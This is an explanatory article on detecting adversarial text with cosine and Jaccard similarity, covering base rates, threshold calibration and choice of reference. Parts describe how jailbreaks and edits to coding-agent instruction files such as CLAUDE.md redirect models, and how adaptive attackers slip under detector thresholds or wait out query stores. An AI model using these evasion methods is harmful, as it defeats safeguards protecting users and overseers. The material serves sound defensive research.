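They call their theorem informal and leave the full proof for text open. The theorem doesn't imply that the two embeddings must be identical, and the angles for shuffled sentences show that real encoders respond to order. The drop in retrieval quality is direct evidence of a trade-off, but the size of the drop may depend on the training recipe. A typical run took about four minutes. In the added examples, the "matching" text was an exact copy of the original, which may have taught the encoders to rely on identical wording.

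Comparing texts word by word can still miss small reversals. Ralev and colleagues also tried a score called MaxSim, which matches each word vector in one text to the closest one in the other and averages the similarities. BERTScore matches words in a similar way. MaxSim gave the small reversals nearly the same score as identical sentences, since almost every word still had a good match. A small neural network that took the whole grid of word-to-word cosines as input, including where the matches occurred, distinguished the reversals from identical sentences much better, but it had to be trained on examples of such reversals.

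### Misspellings and embeddings

The effect of a typo on cosine similarity also depends on the embedding model. Word2Vec has no embedding for a misspelling that was absent from its training text. FastText builds one by averaging the embeddings of the misspelling's character sequences.

*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) proposes embeddings that follow spelling more closely. The method selects about 385 words with varied spellings and describes any other word by its spelling similarity to each of them. This similarity is the length of the shorter word divided by the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one word into the other. A small network then learns from these descriptions in the same way as Word2Vec, so the embeddings reflect both spelling and context.

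For 100 dictionary words, the cosine distance between spelling-aware embeddings (1 minus their cosine similarity) had a correlation of 0.77 with the edit distance between the words. With FastText embeddings trained on the same Facebook posts, the correlation was 0.05. However, FastText did better in a test on detecting posts that beg for likes and shares. With the same preliminary clean-up for both methods, the classifier using FastText reached an AUROC of 0.72 on altered posts, compared with 0.67 for the one using spelling-aware embeddings.

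Embeddings that barely change when a word is misspelled are useful for classifying misspelled text, but they are a drawback for a similarity detector because a one-letter attack hardly lowers the cosine similarity.

### Why scores from different encoders aren't on one scale

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Going by the average angles in the table above, applying a threshold of 0.9 to the same texts would flag both negations and paraphrases with SBERT, only paraphrases with LLaMA3, and neither with OpenELM.

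Some models crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words can have high cosine similarity. Mahajan and colleagues computed the cosines between all pairs of about 80,000 English words. Random pairs tended to score higher with OpenELM, LLaMA and OpenAI's embedding model ADA than with the older encoders or Google's PaLM embeddings.

Crowding compresses the range of cosine scores. Suppose that every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two unrelated texts, whose individual parts are also at right angles to each other, then have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. If the individual parts have a cosine of 0.5, the full embeddings have a cosine of 4.5/5, or 0.9. All scores between unrelated and identical texts fall between 0.8 and 1, so a detector that flags scores below 0.8 flags almost nothing. Subtracting the average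 embedding from each text's embedding removes the shared part, but it changes the scores, so the defender needs a new threshold.

A few dominant dimensions can distort the score in much the same way. In an embedding with 384 entries, where 383 have a size of about 1 and the last is always 50, the last entry adds 2,500 to the sum of products for any two texts. Two texts whose other entries are unrelated would still have a cosine of about 2,500/2,883, or 0.87. If the large entry varies from text to text, it largely determines the score, whatever property of the text it represents.

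Even with one encoder, the same cosine score may not indicate the same closeness in meaning for all words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a cosine about 0.01 lower, so same-meaning uses of a word would score roughly 0.1 lower than those of a word a thousandth as common. Pairs with an identical word form scored 0.056 higher than pairs with different forms. The regression accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so frequency is one of several influences.

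The kind of text matters too. Kersting and colleagues used SONAR embeddings to judge whether a collection supported a passage, based on the passage's cosine distance from the nearest stored sentences. The best threshold was a distance of 0.20 (a similarity of 0.80) for answers about US federal regulations and 0.42 (a similarity of 0.58) for sentences from novels. The tasks also differed, and the paper uses the comparison to promote a rival score, but using either threshold on the other collection would have produced many more errors. A threshold for detecting attacks needs similar calibration, on the encoder and the kind of text that the detector will handle.

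### Can training choices make cosine arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, a study of recommendation systems. These systems learn an embedding for each user and item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings, which is the numerator of the cosine formula.

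Suppose a user has the embedding (2, 1) and two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user's dot products with the items are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first entry of each item by 3 and divide the user's first entry by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.8. If we instead divide the items' first entries by 3 and multiply the user's by 3, the cosine is −0.8. The predictions are the same in all three cases because the dot products don't change.

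Whether training leaves this freedom to rescale depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every rescaled version is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues work out one case in which a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to the user and item matrices separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which leave cosines unchanged. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity.

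Three permitted rescalings and the model with separate penalties produced visibly different patterns of cosine similarity from the same simulated data, which covered 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups.

Steck and colleagues' proof covers linear models trained on dot products, and neither it nor their simulation includes a sentence encoder. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may use different kinds of regularisation, but they don't test this. Even if a finished encoder's cosines are arbitrary in their sense, its weights are fixed, so it gives the same pair of texts the same score each time and a defender can still calibrate a threshold for it.

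Bouhsine replies that the fault lies in the training objective, not in cosine. If training forces every item embedding to have length 1, most rescalings are ruled out. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training would not help, because cosine already divides by their lengths. Many sentence encoders use cosine during training, as Ralev and colleagues did, so Steck and colleagues' result doesn't directly apply to them.

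Bouhsine's proof has a gap, since a rescaling can stretch one dimension and shrink another without changing the items' lengths. For example, the two items above, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0 when scaled to length 1. Stretching their first entries and shrinking their second ones can then turn them into (3, 1)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10, which also have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.8. When many items point in varied directions, such a rescaling generally doesn't exist, and the conclusion holds.

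Bouhsine goes further by claiming that the cosines of encoders trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships". Ralev and colleagues trained their encoders with cosine and used embeddings of length 1, but the encoders still gave high scores to sentences whose meaning a small edit had reversed. Fixing the length during training makes the cosine better defined, but what it registers still depends on which texts the encoder learned from its training examples to tell apart.

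## What must be true for a drop in similarity to be evidence of an attack?

A low similarity score is evidence of an attack only if attacks produce low scores more often than harmless texts do. Forensic scientists express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, use to judge whether two blog posts have the same author. For a detector of adversarial text, the likelihood ratio of a score s is

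LR(s) = P(s | attack) / P(s | harmless)

By Bayes' theorem, it converts the odds of an attack before seeing the score into the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × LR(s)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of an attack unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Low similarity scores would have a ratio below 1 if attackers changed single words while ordinary users rewrote whole sentences.

Ghatpande and colleagues compute the cosine distance between two posts, then convert it to a likelihood ratio using pairs of posts whose authorship they know. A defender would similarly need scores from known attacks and known harmless texts to convert a cosine to a likelihood ratio.

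If a detector reports only whether it flagged a text, the likelihood ratio of a flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. With 80% detection and 5% false positives, that is 16. But this figure is an average over all flagged texts. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and the scores fall as follows:

| Score | Share of attacks | Share of harmless texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
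| Below 0.85 | 78% | 1% | 78 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| All flagged texts | 80% | 5% | 16 |

This detector flags a text that scores 0.87, although such scores are twice as common among harmless texts as among attacks.

### How many flags are attacks?

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. Then 100,000 inputs include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless texts. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts would flag 80 attacks and 4,995 harmless texts. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged texts, or 1.6%, would be attacks.

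| False positive rate | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 44.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 80 | 88.9% |

For half of the flags to be attacks, the likelihood ratio must be 999, which requires a false positive rate of 0.08% at 80% detection. Better detection helps much less, since catching all 100 attacks at a 5% false positive rate would only raise the share of flags that are attacks from 1.6% to 2.0%.

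Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes this argument about computer break-ins. His example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, its false alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expects that staff would stop paying attention to the alarms.

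The table holds detection at 80%, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use signals from inside the victim model to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, caught an average of 74.2% of attacks on Llama-3 across twelve families when it flagged 3.2% of harmless prompts. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

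The likelihood ratio of a flag therefore rose only from about 23 to 29. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the share of flags that are attacks would rise from 2.3% to 2.8%. (With 500 harmless test prompts, the two false positive rates correspond to 16 false alarms and 3, so these ratios are rough.)

After the same flag, an attack is much more probable if the defender already had reason to suspect one. If one in ten messages from an account is an attack, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability that the flagged message is an attack from 10% to 64%.

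### Assumptions behind the detection rates

The 80% and 5% in the example would come from a test. They will hold in practice only if several assumptions about the detector, the texts and the attacker are true.

The reference text must be trustworthy. If an attacker can edit the stored copy as well as the incoming one, the two match and both scores are 1. An attacker can also shift the reference gradually if the detector replaces it with each version it accepts. Suppose a text has 100 distinct words, and each new version swaps a different one of them for a word not already used. Each version has a Jaccard similarity of 0.980 to the previous one, but after twenty versions the similarity to the original is only 0.667. Axelsson describes a similar weakness in detectors that learn normal behaviour, since an attacker can train them to treat an attack as normal. An outdated reference causes the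 opposite error, because the detector flags legitimate revisions.

Some detectors compare an input with a collection of examples, and the choice of examples affects which attacks they catch. MTK uses 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples from SAA, a family of attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, detection of other SAA attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the remaining eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones left SAA detection at 0.2%.

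Attacks must also move a text further from its reference than ordinary changes do. People correct typos, update prices, shorten paragraphs and paste text from programs that encode characters differently. If a routine copy-edit lowers the score more than a one-word attack does, any threshold that lets the copy-edit through also lets the attack through, and the flagged texts are mostly heavily revised ones.

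A detector can measure a change accurately and still fail if the change doesn't matter to the victim model. Jaccard similarity weighs every word equally, and cosine similarity reflects what the encoder learned to separate. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) compared 60 sentence encoders on small edits. Those trained only on questions and answers barely responded to negation, and scored sentences with typos as less similar to the original than sentences with synonyms. A detector built on one of these encoders could flag a typo that doesn't affect the victim model and miss an added "not" that does.

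A detector can instead directly measure how the victim model's output changes when the input is altered. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a method that replaces rare words in the input with more common alternatives. If this lowers the victim's confidence in its original prediction by more than a set amount, the method flags the input.

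A single threshold must work for every encoder, text length and topic the defender uses it with. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Depending on the encoder, between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8.

Text length can also change the scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) cuts the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and reports the average cosine between different comments. As the length rose from 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with the sentence encoder BGE. With another sentence encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Because these scores compare separate comments, they matter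 most for a detector that doesn't have the original text and uses another text as its reference.

Finally, the attacker must not adapt to the detector. An adaptive attacker can compute the same score and discard every edit that scores below the threshold. If detection drops from 80% to 2% while the false positive rate stays at 5%, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.4, so a flag is evidence against an attack. Axelsson expected attacks on detectors to become more common as more organisations used them. Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published attacks that ignore the detector, so their detection rates don't apply to adaptive attacks.

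### Setting a threshold

The defender should first collect harmless texts from the place where the detector will operate and score each against the reference the detector would use. For a system that monitors documents, these texts could be past revisions that someone has checked. Any undiscovered attacks in the sample would lower the detector's threshold and make similar attacks harder to catch.

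A detection threshold set on convenient substitutes for real users' prompts can produce a very different false positive rate in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false positives. On prompts from real chatbot users, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the victim model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts produced fewer false positives, so sample size doesn't explain the gap.

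The tolerable false positive rate, α, depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a false alarm does. A team that receives 100,000 texts a day and can review 50 flagged texts needs a rate of about 0.05%. The threshold is the score that a share α of the harmless sample falls below. With 1,000 harmless texts and α = 1%, about ten score below the threshold.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, use a version of this rule that accounts for the size of the sample. They work on detecting AI-written text, but the rule applies to any score. For an incoming text x, count the k texts among m harmless ones that look at least as suspicious. For a similarity detector, these are the texts that score as low as x or lower. Then compute

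p(x) = (1 + k) / (m + 1)

and flag x if p(x) ≤ α. If the incoming harmless texts come from the same source as the sample, the false positive rate is at most α on average over possible samples. The smallest possible value of p(x) is 1/(m + 1), so the rule can't flag anything at α = 1% with fewer than 99 harmless texts, or at α = 0.1% with fewer than 999.

The rate for any one sample can still miss the target. When Janga and Zhan aimed for 5% and repeated their test on 300 random splits of the data, the actual rate typically varied by about 1.7 percentage points in either direction.

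Texts of different lengths need separate samples. Many detectors of AI-written text average a score over all tokens, and averages over few tokens vary more. Suppose a threshold gives a false positive rate of α at length n₀, and the average score of human texts doesn't depend on length. Janga and Zhan show that the rate at length n is then approximately

1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A rate of 1% becomes 12.2% at a quarter of the length.

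In their experiments, a 5% threshold set on 200-token texts flagged 29.4% of 10-token human texts with the Binoculars detector. With a detector that uses the average log-probability of the tokens, it flagged only 1.0%, because the average score of human texts changed with length. The formula doesn't apply directly to Jaccard or cosine, but a harmless one-word change also lowers both scores more in short texts, so a threshold set on long texts will tend to flag too many short ones.

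*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) describes a method that divides texts into length intervals and sets a threshold for each. The intervals have to be narrow enough for one threshold to suit every length in them. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at the short end and 1.4% at the long end. With a separate threshold for each tested length, the average false positive rate stayed between 4.9% and 5.0%.

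Matching the length doesn't control for topic. At 50 tokens, the log-probability detector, using one threshold for a mixture of sources, had a false positive rate of 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news articles. A detector can therefore meet its overall target for false positives while flagging one group of users far too often.

Some texts are too short for any threshold to work well. Janga and Zhan use separate AI-written texts to estimate the detection rate at each length. If the upper end of the confidence interval is below a chosen minimum, their system returns no verdict at that length. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. A similarity detector could use the same rule for messages of only a few words.

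Changing the encoder means setting the thresholds again. Tacheny offers a partial shortcut by fitting an increasing function that converts each encoder's cosine into the average human similarity rating. Before this conversion, between 29.0% and 73.4% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 also had a human rating of at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. Afterwards, the range was 78.9% to 85.9%. But an increasing function can't reverse the order of two scores, so if an encoder places a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, the conversion won't correct that.

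The last step is to measure detection on attacks not used to choose the encoder or threshold, and to report each kind of attack separately, because an average can hide a failure. MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA attacks against Llama-3 at the 5% threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.918. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so a small error in setting the threshold could make it miss most of these attacks. The test should also include attacks optimised against the detector.

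### What does using both scores add?

Suppose that a flag from cosine and a flag from Jaccard each have a likelihood ratio of 16, so that either flag alone raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 1.6%. If the two scores were independent among attacks and among harmless texts, both flags together would have a ratio of 16 × 16 = 256 and raise the probability to 20%. If the two scores always flagged the same texts, the second flag would add nothing and the probability would stay at 1.6%. Cosine and Jaccard both respond to changes in wording, so multiplying their ratios will usually overstate the evidence.

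Ghatpande and colleagues deal with correlated scores by using logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each one. With cosine c and Jaccard similarity J, the formula would be

log(odds of an attack) = a + b₁c + b₂J

where a, b₁ and b₂ come from labelled examples. The intercept a also reflects the share of attacks among those examples, so the defender has to adjust it to the share expected in use. In their authorship study, Ghatpande and colleagues combined five measures of writing style with two embedding-based scores. The combination gave larger likelihood ratios when they pointed to the right answer and less extreme ones when they pointed to the wrong one.

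In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tried logistic regression on cosine and Jaccard similarity to detect rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. Including Jaccard made sense because the best cosine threshold differed between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, by 0.11 to 0.56 across nine encoder configurations and two tasks.

Frias fitted the formula to one collection of sentence pairs and tested it on two others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.750 on the project's own test collection but 0.533 on a collection written in a separate session without access to the first. In the project's own collection, faithful rewrites averaged a Jaccard score of 0.33, and rewrites that changed the meaning averaged about 0.65. In the separate collection, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so Jaccard was no longer reliable. The two collections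 had only five and ten faithful rewrites, so the exact scores are uncertain. Even so, a defender should test any combined rule on texts by people who didn't help to build it.

A simpler approach is to set a threshold for each score and treat the four combinations of high and low as separate results. The likelihood ratio of each combination is the share of attacks that fall into it divided by the share of harmless texts that do. If each score alone has a 5% false positive rate, flagging a text when either score is low can raise the rate to as much as 10%. Setting each threshold to give a 2.5% false positive rate keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

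| Cosine | Jaccard | Harmless edits | Hostile edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Correcting a typo in a long text | Reversing an instruction by changing one word |
| High | Low | Paraphrasing or translating | Paraphrasing or translating to mislead the victim |
| Low | High | Correcting a false statement by adding "not" | Adding "not" to a true statement, scrambling the words |
| Low | Low | Replacing an outdated text, using the wrong reference | Replacing the text, adding a long unrelated passage |

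The position of an edit in this table depends on the encoder, the length of the text and the thresholds.

When both scores are high, the text has probably changed little, but a small change can be enough for an attack. One of Frias's examples is "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" gives a cosine of 0.961 and a Jaccard score of 10/12, or 0.833.

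A high cosine with a low Jaccard score suggests that two texts express similar content in different words. With a multilingual encoder, a faithful translation can have a high cosine to the original even though the two share almost no words. The translation may be harmless, as when a customer prefers another language, but one made to get past a model's safeguards could produce the same scores. The jailbreaks that Tehabsim and colleagues tested included requests translated into Zulu.

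The reverse pattern, a low cosine with a high Jaccard score, can reveal changes that a token set misses. Scrambling the word order of a text leaves its Jaccard score at 1, but with some models it greatly changes the direction of the embedding. Adding "not" may also lower the cosine sharply if the encoder was trained to separate contradictory sentences. But an editor who corrects "The clinic is open on Monday" to "The clinic is not open on Monday" makes the same edit as an attacker who wants to mislead patients, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

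If both scores are low, the two texts differ in wording and, by the encoder's measure, in content. Adding a long unrelated passage to a short request can lower both scores, and so can comparing a harmless message with the wrong reference. The defender should check that the detector used the right reference before treating the text as an attack.

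## What can a deployed detector compare the text with?

A deployed detector rarely has the original version of an incoming text, so the defender must compare the text with something else. There are four main options, and the choice determines whether a low or high similarity score is suspicious.

| Reference text | Suspicious score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored approved version | Low | Passing a short but harmful edit to a long text |
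| Cleaned copy of the input | Low | Flagging names, dialect and technical terms |
| Earlier queries | High | Flagging templates and repeated harmless requests |
| Library of known attacks | High | Missing attacks with new wording |

### A stored approved version

Some texts are supposed to stay the same, such as a contract template or the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. The defender can store an approved version, compare the current text with it and treat a low similarity score as suspicious.

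Madatha applies this idea to coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They read instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can edit those files can redirect the agent. Madatha's monitor compares the current file with the last version that a person reviewed. It standardises the spacing and line endings, turns each version into a set of words and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. A score of at least 0.80 counts as low risk, between 0.60 and 0.80 as medium risk, and anything lower as high risk. A high-risk result makes the project's automated checks fail until someone reviews the file.

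The argument for Jaccard is that an attacker would probably edit such a file by adding a few critical words to legitimate instructions. Madatha's example is `--no-verify`, an option that makes the version-control program Git skip certain checks. According to this argument, edit distance counts the addition as a single step, whereas Jaccard responds to any new word, regardless of its position or frequency.

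But in the paper's own table, Jaccard similarity hardly changes either when a few words are added. By the insertion formula, n/(n + k), one new word in a file of 100 distinct words gives a score of 0.990, and ten new words give 0.909. Both count as low risk, as does every other entry in the table, including ten new words in a file of 50 (0.833). One new word in 100 is a change of about 1% whether the monitor counts edits or compares sets. Comparing the sets does identify `--no-verify` as new, but the score doesn't include that information, so a list of the new words would be more useful to a reviewer.

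Madatha acknowledges that the monitor will miss single added words and says the risk bands are defaults that still need calibration. In a file with 100 distinct words, an attacker can add 25 new ones, enough for two or three complete instructions, and stay in the low-risk band. The file reaches the high-risk band only after 67 new words are added.

When an approved version exists, the defender can compare cryptographic hashes to check whether the text has changed, without using a similarity score. A hash such as SHA-256 is a short code computed from a file's bytes, and changing even one byte almost certainly changes the code. Madatha's system checks hashes when it installs a file, and in tests it rejected all ten tampered files. The other reported tests cover excessive permissions and forbidden commands, but none covers the Jaccard monitor.

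After a hash reveals a change, a line-by-line comparison (a diff) shows a reviewer what changed. There may be few changes to review. Madatha also surveyed 6,145 agent instruction files in public repositories and found that 58% had never been revised since they were added, although the median file was only four months old. An organisation with too many changes to read could use Jaccard to sort them by size, but an edit that deletes one "not" would then rank near the bottom.

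Hashes and similarity scores can't reliably reveal tampering if the attacker can also alter the reference. Madatha's system protects its record of installed files with a keyed checksum, but by default any program running under the same user account can read the key and forge the checksum. The approved version, or at least its hash, should be stored where neither the agent nor its ordinary user can change it.

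### A cleaned copy of the input

Most incoming messages have no approved version. The defender can instead run the message x through a program c that tries to undo an attacker's edits, and compute s(x, c(x)), the similarity between the message and its cleaned copy. A low score means the program changed a lot, which is suspicious if the program mostly changes text that an attacker has altered.

The simplest cleaner is a spelling corrector. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a survey of attacks and defences, describes spelling checks as a detection method specific to text. It lists them as one of the two main defences, along with training the victim model on adversarial texts.

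The trouble is that the score can't separate the attacker's edits from the cleaner's own changes. Suppose that a text has n distinct words, that the cleaner repairs a words the attacker misspelled, and that it also changes b words the attacker never touched. If each change replaces a word with one that is new to the text, then

J(x, c(x)) = (n − a − b) / (n + a + b)

Only the sum a + b affects the score. If an attacker misspells two words in a 20-word message, and the corrector repairs both and changes nothing else, the score is 18/22, or 0.818. A harmless 20-word message from a patient might contain a surname, a drug name and a dialect word that are missing from the corrector's dictionary. If the corrector replaces all three, the score is 17/23, or 0.739. A detector that flags scores below 0.80 would therefore flag the patient's message and miss the attack.

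In longer texts, the cleaner's unnecessary changes can hide the attack. Suppose that a corrector changes between 5 and 15 words in harmless texts of 200 distinct words, depending on the writer and topic. The Jaccard similarity between the original and corrected texts then ranges from 0.951 down to 0.860. If the corrector makes ten unnecessary changes to another such text and also repairs an attacker's three misspellings, the score is 187/213, or 0.878, which is within the harmless range.

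Text by people who write in a second language, use technical vocabulary or mix languages would get low scores most often. The defender can reduce these errors by adding names and specialist terms to the dictionary and by setting separate thresholds for different sources of text.

An attack that uses correctly spelled words produces the opposite error. "Films" is spelled correctly, so a spelling corrector would not change the altered film review, and the score would be 1. The same is true of "the tough trash" and of the sentence about Jeff Dean that Jia and Liang added to their football paragraph.

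A defender could have a language model paraphrase the whole input, then compare the input with the paraphrase. Many attacks depend on exact wording, which a paraphrase is likely to change. But paraphrasing also changes the wording of harmless text, so Jaccard is a poor way to compare the two. The faithful rewrites in one of Frias's collections had an average Jaccard score of only 0.33.

Cosine similarity allows for different wording, but not always for as much as a paraphrase introduces. Using SBERT, Mahajan and colleagues measured average angles that correspond to cosines of about 0.74 for paraphrases and 0.95 for synonym replacements. With that encoder, the paraphrasing program would usually change the text's embedding more than a synonym attack had.

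A good paraphrase also preserves any change of meaning that the attacker made. If someone changes "You must not open the valve" to "You must now open the valve", a faithful paraphrase of the altered sentence will also instruct the reader to open the valve. The altered sentence and its paraphrase have the same meaning, so their cosine similarity is high. The detector has no access to the original prohibition, and nothing in the altered sentence indicates that there was one.

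Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then back. The round trip tends to replace unusual wording with more common wording, which can undo some attacks but can also damage idioms, names and jokes. The damage is likely to be worse in languages that the translation system handles poorly, so their speakers would face more false alarms. A grammatical sentence that an attacker inserted would usually remain after both translations.

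A cleaned copy is therefore a good substitute for the original only if the cleaner undoes the attacker's edit and leaves everything else unchanged. A defender with such a cleaner could give the cleaned copy to the victim model, and wouldn't need the similarity score to stop the attack. Other detectors compare the victim model's responses to altered copies of an input instead of comparing the texts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, lists this approach.

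### Earlier queries

Attackers who can't see inside the victim model have to learn from its outputs, so their programs often submit many versions of a text. Because the final text must stay close to the original, many of these versions are close to one another. A detector that stores past queries can check whether a new query is a near-copy of an earlier one. In this comparison, a high similarity score is suspicious.

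Suppose an attack program replaces three words, one at a time, in a review of 19 distinct words. Each new version and the one before it have 20 distinct words between them and share 18, for a Jaccard score of 0.90. The last version scores only 0.727 against the original. The detector can link the queries by comparing successive versions, even if it can't identify which of them, if any, was the original.

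This approach is called stateful detection. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) divides such a defence into a classifier to protect, a feature extractor that converts each query into a form suitable for comparison, a store Q of earlier queries and a threshold τ. The detector flags a new query x if

max s(x, q) > τ, taken over all q in Q

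It can then reject the query or ban the account.

The idea of comparing an input with earlier ones comes from image classification. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes training a neural network to recognise similar images and using it to detect the long runs of near-copies that attack programs send. The network gives each image an embedding, and the detector measures the distance from a new embedding to its nearest neighbours among the stored ones. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between u and v is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so an upper limit on distance is equivalent to a lower limit on cosine similarity.

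*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses a fingerprint that resembles MinHash. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, hashes short stretches of the image and keeps a small selection of the hashes. If enough of these match those of any stored image, it flags the query.

They tested Blacklight on five attacks, most of which need thousands of queries. It usually raised an alarm within the first two to six queries, though one attack went undetected for nearly 40 on average. With four of the attacks, it flagged more than 90% of queries, compared with less than 2% for the 2019 method. This share matters because an attacker who loses one account can continue from another. When the system rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded, whereas between 78% and 100% did with the 2019 method.

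Text attacks may be harder to catch than image attacks because they can use far fewer queries. The TextAttack run described earlier needed only about 33 per review. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated faster image attacks by keeping only a fraction of the recorded queries. With 50 queries per attack, Blacklight still detected at least 89% of attacks of each type. With ten, the detection rate ranged from 31% to 100%.

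An attacker can also wait out the detector more easily when the attack is short. To save storage, the defender clears the store every day or two, so an attacker can stop after each rejection and resume once the store is empty. The fastest image attack needed the store to be cleared 1,092 times on average, which would take about three years if it were cleared daily. A text attack of 33 queries could finish in about a month at one query a day.

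Stateful detection also doesn't help against attackers who don't need to experiment on the victim model. They can develop the text on their own copy of a similar model, or write it by hand, and submit it once.

Harmless users also send near-copies. A person may correct a typo and resend a message, and a company's software may put each customer's details into the same long template. If two such requests have 200 distinct words each and differ in ten of them, their Jaccard score is 190/210, or 0.905. That is slightly higher than the score of 0.90 between consecutive queries in the attack on the 19-word review.

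As the store grows, accidental matches also become more common. If a harmless query has probability p of matching any one of N stored queries, and the matches are independent, its chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a harmless query has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given stored query, its chance of causing a false alarm is 9.5% with 100,000 stored queries and 63% with a million, assuming the matches are independent. Real queries aren't independent, but a threshold that works for a small store can still produce too many false alarms for a large one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies unexpected similarity between harmless queries as a weakness of comparing queries one pair at a time. It also warns that attackers can adjust the size and direction of their changes to keep each query just outside the threshold.

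Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured how often harmless near-copies cause false alarms. They mixed the first 50 queries of each image attack with 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 stills from video cameras. The table gives average results over five attacks for Blacklight with its recommended settings, Blacklight with settings tuned for accuracy, and their own method. CIFAR-10 contains small images, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

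| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Harmless images flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | Harmless images flagged, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

(One passage in the paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries. They would then have to add up to 100%, which they don't, so the table uses the standard definitions, which the paper gives elsewhere.)

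Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Tuning removed them, but the tuned detector missed a third of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on ImageNet. A system whose users rarely send near-copies would have fewer false alarms, so the defender has to measure the false-alarm rate on real traffic.

Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding a second test. When their detector finds a run of similar queries, it checks how the victim model's confidence in the first query's label changes over time. An attack program uses each answer to choose its next query, so the confidence tends to follow a trend. Camera stills showed no such trend in their tests, even in their original order.

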